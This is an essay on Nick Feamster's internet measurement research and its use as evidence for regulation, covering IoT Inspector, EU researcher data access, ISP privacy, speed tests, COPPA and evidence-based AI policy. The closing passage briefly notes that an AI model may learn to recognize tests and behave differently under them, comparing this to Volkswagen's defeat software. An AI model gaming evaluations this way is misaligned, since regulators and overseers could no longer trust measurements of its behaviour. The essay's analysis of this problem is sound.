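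A user installs the program, reads a consent form and chooses which devices to monitor, such as a television. The program then sends the television and the router messages that appear to come from each other, so that the traffic between them passes through the user's computer. It uploads a record of which servers the television contacts and how much data it exchanges with them. In return, the user sees this activity on screen. Researchers can collect this data without the manufacturer's agreement. Within months of the program's release in April 2019, 4,322 people had installed it and contributed data from 44,956 devices. In an early part of this data, televisions from 14 of 19 manufacturers contacted advertising or tracking services.

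The project also had to deal with privacy, because one person's consent doesn't cover everyone in a home. The researchers tried to exclude phones and computers from the uploads, disguised the devices' hardware addresses and let users delete data later. Seven other research groups soon asked about using the dataset, so the team also had to manage access to it.

Edge data has other limits. IoT Inspector can show that a television contacts an advertising company, but not what the company does with the information. Its users were volunteers with Mac or Linux computers, who probably differ from most television owners. Clark and claffy note more generally that edge measurements often allow only inference. Outsiders can study content moderation by posting test material and seeing what happens to it, as Matias, Hounsel and Feamster did with political ads. This can catch wrong decisions, but it can't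 show how often a platform wrongly removes what real users post.

Data gathered by outsiders has changed company behavior and public policy, and *The Case for Transparency* (Shiffman and Silverman, 2025) collects examples. Airbnb had argued that its hosts mostly rented out rooms in their homes or a single unit. Activists and researchers collected the listings from its website and found hosts with many units, in some cities hundreds, and several cities then regulated short-term rentals. In Myanmar, Ray Serrato analyzed about 15,000 Facebook posts by supporters of a hardline nationalist group and showed that activity in an anti-Rohingya group had surged, which added to the pressure on Facebook to act. Shiffman and Silverman chose cases with clear results, so the examples don't show how often such research succeeds. The project that collected the Airbnb listings still supplies data to New York,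 but Facebook later withdrew the official tool Serrato had used.

### Vetted access in Europe

Other companies also withdrew access they had provided voluntarily. X, formerly Twitter, ended free access for academic researchers in 2023, and Facebook's owner Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used tool for following public posts, in 2024, as Boutopoulou (2026) recounts in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*. By then, the Digital Services Act already required the largest services in Europe to give researchers access to data.

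Article 40 of the Act resembles Feamster's clearinghouse, with national regulators as the independent third party. Under Article 40(4), researchers who want data that a company doesn't publish must apply to a regulator. They must show that they are independent of commercial interests, can protect the data and need it to study "systemic risks" in the EU. They must also disclose their funding and commit to publishing their results. The regulator in the country where the platform has its European base decides the application. In most cases that is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán. Applicants may come from outside the EU, so Feamster could apply from Chicago.

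The purpose test is much broader than the one in the FCC proposal. Peers (2026) explains in *Digital Services Act* that systemic risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to human rights and elections. An audit of wrongful removals would meet the test because it concerns freedom of expression. Article 40 is also compulsory, unlike Feamster's proposal. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the Act, and has already fined X in a case that covered researchers' access to public data. In August 2026 it added ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox to the list of services with these duties.

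The arrangement also handles the appointment and payment of reviewers better. Platforms pay the Commission an annual fee for supervision, but they don't choose the officials who vet researchers. They do hire and pay the auditors who check their compliance with the same Act each year. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, found the Act's risk assessments and audits so long and legalistic that they built an AI tool to search them.

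So far, though, vetted access has produced very little. Regulators had received 49 applications by May 19, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). In *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, Bruns (2026) reported that Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, told a conference in September that regulators had not approved any. Applicants also have to describe data they have never seen. The Act requires platforms to publish catalogues of their data, but Weller found these superficial.

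One rejected application was for research close to the audit that Feamster wanted. In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe asking for TikTok data about Romania's 2024 presidential election, including posts that users had reported and TikTok's internal enforcement guidelines. They applied on the day the portal opened in October 2025 and were rejected the following February. The application failed on five of seven grounds. For example, the team didn't prove its academic status because it had sent documents in a language that the Irish regulator couldn't accept. It also gave too little detail about data security and why it needed the data.

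Goanta and Iamnitchi blame themselves for much of this. They now advise treating an application as a legal procedure that a university conducts with its lawyers and security officers. This is sensible but favors universities that have such staff to spare. They also doubt that access will make research easy to check, because the team that gets the data can't share it with peer reviewers. Feamster had hoped that a clearinghouse would let other researchers reproduce work based on company data, and Article 40 may not achieve that even after approvals begin.

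The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Access* (November 2025) proposes giving researchers much public data without case-by-case approval. Platforms would open four kinds of influential public material: posts that reach very large audiences, the accounts of politicians and governments, those of other prominent people, and business accounts and advertising. They would provide a regularly updated feed or archive, answer requests for special datasets, and let researchers collect the material themselves. Researchers could then check whether the company's own data is complete. Permission to collect would also remove a legal worry, since many platforms' terms forbid automated collection. Schaffner and colleagues gathered platforms' policy pages despite such terms, citing a US court ruling in their defense.

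*Better Access* is a voluntary framework, which its authors describe as a minimum for access rather than a maximum. An archive of politicians' posts would make Feamster's Politwoops idea easier to implement, because researchers could see which prominent posts had later disappeared. The archive would do little for an ordinary Rohingya user whose post was removed after a campaign of complaints, since that post would probably never have been archived.

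## Measurement as evidence for regulation

Regulators who can't see a company's data often rely on technical experts to explain what is in it. Feamster has usually limited the expert's role to correcting the facts in a policy dispute and saying what to measure. He often declines to say which rule he would choose.

### What internet providers can see

He took this role in March 2016, while the FCC was considering its privacy rule for internet providers. Peter Swire and his co-authors had just issued their 125-page working paper, in which they argued that providers see a limited amount and that other companies often see more. Swire cited it again that July in testimony to a Senate committee, *How Will the FCC's Proposed Privacy Regulations Affect Consumers and Competition?* (2016). An industry group had helped to fund the paper, and its supporters included AT&T, Comcast and Verizon, according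 to Eggerton, in *Study*. Swire and his co-authors said the views were their own.

On March 3 Feamster wrote to FCC chairman Tom Wheeler that the paper contained "many technical inaccuracies and omissions". He published much of the letter on the CITP blog as *What Your ISP (Probably) Knows About You*. "I am not taking a position in this policy debate," he wrote, but he wanted the debate to start from an accurate account of what providers can see.

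To answer Swire's point about people's many devices and connections, Feamster cited measurements from routers that his group had placed in about 30 homes. The median home in developed countries had about five devices connected at once. The researchers could tell from the timing and volume of traffic alone what kinds of devices these were, how heavily people used them and sometimes when someone was home or asleep. Comcast alone had 10 million Wi-Fi hotspots, so customers who went out sometimes stayed on their provider's network.

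Encryption hides the contents of a message, but a device usually has to look up an internet address before it sends one. In 2016 these lookups were generally unencrypted, so a Nest thermostat could be identified by the Nest domain it looked up. Many household devices encrypted nothing. Virtual private networks offered only partial protection, because many still sent the lookups to the customer's internet provider and most household devices couldn't run one.

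Swire replied the same day that he had claimed only that providers don't see everything, not that they learn nothing. He said encrypted traffic on the internet's backbone had risen from 13 to 49 percent since April 2014. His paper had acknowledged that a provider can still see which site a customer visits, for how long, and how much data passes. He called Feamster's facts "essentially complementary" to his own. On March 9 Feamster added a note to his post conceding that many of Swire's points were hard to disprove without better data, but he maintained that the paper didn't tell the whole story.

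That was his better objection. Upturn, a technology policy group, similarly found Swire's paper accurate in most details but thought it could mislead readers, according to its report *What ISPs Can See* (2016). But Feamster went beyond his evidence when he concluded that a provider can see much more traffic, from many more devices, than other companies. He had no matching measurements of what Google or Facebook could see, so his data didn't settle Swire's comparison.

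In a comment under the Princeton CITP post, Feamster said he didn't know whether any provider analyzed traffic as his group had, and that he assumed providers mainly wanted to run their networks well. A reader objected that Comcast had already inserted advertisements into its customers' web traffic. The FCC needed to know what providers were able to do, to see what a rule might have to prevent, and what they were actually doing, to judge how urgent the rule was.

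Although the letter took no position, it helped supporters of new privacy rules, because it criticized Swire's paper, which was useful to companies that opposed them. Feamster does sometimes take positions. In an interview with Kelly (2017), in *WWS Reacts*, he wanted to keep the net neutrality rules against blocking, throttling and paid priority. But he was open to ending the treatment of providers as public utilities, a change providers also wanted, because that status put them under a different regulator from Google, which increasingly competed with them. These were judgments about fairness and competition, which measurements of home traffic couldn't settle.

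### Why one speed figure misleads

Internet speed looks easier to check than privacy. The FCC has speed-measuring devices in several thousand volunteers' homes, and in 2017 New York's attorney general asked residents to test their connections and submit the results for an investigation of internet providers.

A speed test sends as much data as it can between a user's device and a server, usually for a few seconds, and calculates how much arrived per second. The slowest link on the route limits the result. If a customer pays for 1,000 megabits per second (Mbps) but has Wi-Fi that carries only 200, the test will show 200 at most. In *Measuring Internet Speed*, Feamster and Livingood (2019) explain that a decade earlier the slowest link was usually the provider's line into the home, the link regulators wanted to measure. As those lines became faster, the slowest link was more often somewhere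 else on the route.

The bottleneck often moved to the Wi-Fi. An earlier study that Feamster co-wrote had found that once a home's line delivered more than 25 Mbps, the Wi-Fi was almost always the limit. He later gave the FTC a figure of 35 Mbps, which he warned was out of date. In one pair of tests, a phone on Wi-Fi measured just under half the speed that the router had measured moments before. Some phones were also too old for fast connections, such as the iPhone 5s, which was unlikely to reach 100 Mbps on any plan.

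The distance to the server matters because of TCP, the protocol that carries most web traffic. A TCP sender waits for acknowledgments, so a longer round trip slows the connection. If it sends one megabyte, or 8 megabits, per round trip, it reaches 400 Mbps when the trip takes 20 milliseconds but only 200 Mbps when it takes 40. The Internet Health Test mistakenly located a Princeton computer in Philadelphia, then tested it against a server in New York, more than 50 miles from Princeton. Ookla's Speedtest chose a server 21 miles away.

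TCP also begins slowly and speeds up until it starts losing data. A test that counts this slow start will underestimate the line's speed, and so will a test that uses only one connection, because a single loss can slow the whole transfer. Earlier research had recommended using at least four connections at once.

Feamster presented many of these problems to the FTC on March 20, 2019, at a hearing transcribed as *Competition and Consumer Protection in the 21st Century* (2019). The agency had recently regained authority over broadband companies and wanted to know how to check the speeds they advertised. He told the panel that even a poor test measures something, and that what matters is matching the test to the claim.

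Another panelist, Laura Brett, gave examples of how hard this is from her work at the National Advertising Division, which reviews disputes between advertisers. The division had accepted speed data from users' phones as support for T-Mobile's claim that its network was less likely to slow down than its rivals', but it rejected similar data when Sprint claimed that Verizon's network was slowing down. Verizon had begun selling unlimited plans and was giving some heavy users lower priority, which could have distorted the results.

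Even an accurate speed figure is a poor guide to how well a connection works. About five years before the hearing, Feamster's group had found that web pages stopped loading faster once a connection reached roughly 16 Mbps. Video calls need a steady delay more than extra speed. He suggested observing the traffic of real applications to estimate how long a video takes to start, how sharp it is and how often it stops. His group could already recognize a Netflix or YouTube stream and measure its data rate, but he said that how to relate such measurements to viewers' experience was still an open question. The method would also need strict privacy limits, since his letter to the FCC had shown how much traffic reveals about a household.

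In a separate talk that morning, Feamster discussed slowdowns between companies' networks. His example was Netflix, Comcast and Cogent, which carries traffic between other networks. Netflix and Comcast could both benefit from a direct link, but each wanted the other to pay for it. He declined to make "normative statements" about who should. When Netflix's traffic slowed, tests from people's homes couldn't show whether the fault was at Comcast, at Cogent or at the connection between them. He wanted to combine outside tests with the companies' own figures for the capacity and use of their links. Some providers had shared such figures with his group, though under agreements that the numbers would be combined and some of the detail hidden.

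### Writing with a Comcast employee

Two months later Feamster and Livingood made six recommendations for speed tests.

| Recommendation | Reason |
|---|---|
| Retire the Network Diagnostic Test (NDT), the tool behind the Internet Health Test | It uses one connection and can't reliably measure 100 Mbps or more |
| Run tests from apps, routers or dedicated devices | Tests in a web browser can't exceed several hundred Mbps |
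| Account for the whole route when analyzing results | Wi-Fi, old devices and overloaded servers can all lower the figure |
| Test to several destinations at once | One server or route may not keep up with a very fast line |
| Measure the quality of applications as well | Video can stutter on a fast connection |
| Adopt open, standard methods | Tests average and discard results in different ways, often without disclosing how |

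A co-author from a provider can know things that a university researcher doesn't. For example, the paper gives the speed that Comcast had set for the line in its example tests, a figure that an outsider often can't confirm. David Clark of MIT told the FTC hearing that even the FCC's own program has to ask providers which speed each volunteer has bought.

Comcast also benefits if regulators blame slow results on something other than the provider. The title page names Livingood's employer, but the paper has no separate statement of interests. NDT tends to give low figures, so retiring it would remove evidence that makes providers look bad. However, the case against NDT doesn't depend on Comcast's claims, because Clark showed the hearing that several tools could measure close to 1,000 Mbps on a very fast line, while NDT fell far short.

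Other passages deserve more suspicion. Feamster and Livingood write, without citing evidence, that providers' regional and backbone networks usually have spare capacity except after disasters or temporary faults. They also attribute a fall of up to 90 percent in NDT results in 2013 to a bottleneck in Cogent's network. Yet Feamster had just told the FTC that outsiders couldn't tell which company was at fault in what seems to be the same dispute. The paper's account is more convenient for Comcast. Livingood may have had better evidence, but the paper doesn't cite any.

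Later work supports their general warning. The *NSF Broadband Research 2020 Report* (2021) noted that results from common speed tests run in one household at nearly the same time could differ by a factor of two, and that the FCC's program still used proprietary methods. *A Comparative Analysis of Ookla Speedtest and Measurement Labs Network Diagnostic Test* (2022) examined a later version of NDT. *Characterizing the Impact of Active Queue Management on Speed Test Measurements* (2025) found that speeds can vary considerably during a single test, so an average hides important changes. Even with better tests, the FTC would have to decide how far below its advertised speed a provider may fall before the advertisement becomes deceptive.

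### Testing a privacy rule against parents' views

In *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of Privacy Regulation* (2019), Feamster and two Princeton colleagues, Apthorpe and Varghese, asked whether the requirements of the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) matched what parents find acceptable. COPPA limits what companies may collect online from children under 13, and the FTC's guidance has explicitly included internet-connected toys since 2017.

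The researchers used the theory of contextual integrity, which judges privacy by whether a transfer of information suits its social context. The theory describes each transfer by the person the information is about, the sender, the type of information, the recipient and the condition attached. For example, a smart doll might send audio of a child to its manufacturer if the parent has consented. The researchers took most of their conditions from the FTC's compliance guide and combined them with five toys, 12 types of information and two recipients. They dropped unrealistic combinations, such as a toy speaker that records heart rate. This left 1,056 transfers to compare, some with no condition attached.

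Each parent rated 33 transfers involving one toy and one type of information, from −2 (completely unacceptable) to 2 (completely acceptable). The researchers kept 195 of 296 responses, which gave about six ratings for each transfer. Most of the discarded responses had failed an attention check.

On average, parents rated a transfer 0.73 points higher when it came with a COPPA condition. They rated conditions about notice and consent 0.43 points higher than those about security and confidentiality, although they gave lower ratings to permission included in a privacy policy. They disapproved of using the information for advertising, which COPPA also prohibits for the types of data in the survey. This shows that parents weren't simply approving of anything with a condition attached. They also disliked most transfers of a child's birthday, but only 11 parents rated those.

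Apthorpe and colleagues concluded that COPPA generally fits parents' expectations. The averages support this, but they don't show that the law protects children. Parents who had heard of COPPA rated transfers 0.75 points higher than those who hadn't, and the researchers worried that this trust was misplaced because many toys and apps probably broke the law. The study didn't test protections that COPPA lacks, so parents may want a stricter law. Women and people with high incomes were overrepresented in the sample.

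The method assumes that a privacy rule should match what most people already consider acceptable. Apthorpe and colleagues acknowledge that lawmakers may instead want to protect a vulnerable minority or change people's expectations, in which case a poor match wouldn't be a failure. They suggest that lawmakers could use such surveys to compare drafts of a law.

### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

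Feamster has no known op-ed, agency comment or testimony on AI regulation from 2020 to 2026. He did not write any of the works discussed below, but his experience with internet providers is relevant to their arguments about how much evidence a regulator should have before acting.

In 2024 the computer scientist Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued that risks should "meet a high evidentiary standard" before governments commit to far-reaching AI policies. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, replied that too high a standard can keep regulators from getting the evidence, because companies hold much of it and choose what to disclose. The tobacco and fossil fuel industries had also called for more research in order to delay regulation.

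Casper and his co-authors accept that a lack of evidence can be a reason to postpone limits on what developers may do with AI. But they think it is also a reason to adopt rules that produce evidence sooner, such as requirements to register powerful systems, report incidents and submit to outside risk assessments. By July 2025 Bommasani and many of the same co-authors supported similar steps, including more disclosure by companies and legal protection for outside researchers. They also acknowledged that industries had used appeals to evidence to justify inaction. The two sides now differ mainly over how much proof should come before costly restrictions.

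Feamster's argument with Swire supports Casper and colleagues on one point. Feamster couldn't disprove some of Swire's claims without better data, and the internet providers were the ones who could supply it. If the FCC had waited for proof, the providers could have delayed the rule by keeping their data private. Feamster's preferred remedy was to combine company disclosure with outside measurement. This resembles the rules that Casper and colleagues want to adopt early, though he proposed it for internet providers, not AI developers.

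Broadband is an easier case, however, because a connection that slows down every evening gives regulators many chances to measure the problem and correct a bad rule. Feamster's work on broadband offers little guidance about harms that haven't happened yet or that would be irreversible the first time they occurred. He also doesn't say who should bear the burden of proof while experts disagree.

Evidence that regulators already have can also become unreliable. In *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, an essay in the summer 2026 issue of Issues in Science and Technology, Urs Gasser, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Fabienne Marco argue that a measure stops working once people aim for it. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that detected emissions tests and changed how the car ran, but an AI model may learn to recognize a test without anyone intending it. Gasser and his colleagues recommend using several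 measures together, regularly checking that each still measures what it should, and giving every major set of tests an expiry date.

Feamster and Livingood had described a simple version of this problem. After the 2013 slowdown, NDT results improved when Cogent began giving test traffic priority over other traffic, so the tests no longer showed what ordinary users were getting. They recommended that networks disclose such treatment and wanted more than one kind of measurement. They also wanted test methods to be public and standard, which makes results comparable but lets companies know exactly what to optimize. A broadband regulator could publish the method and keep the times and servers secret, so that a network couldn't easily pick out the test traffic. This would help less with an AI model that can recognize a test from the questions.
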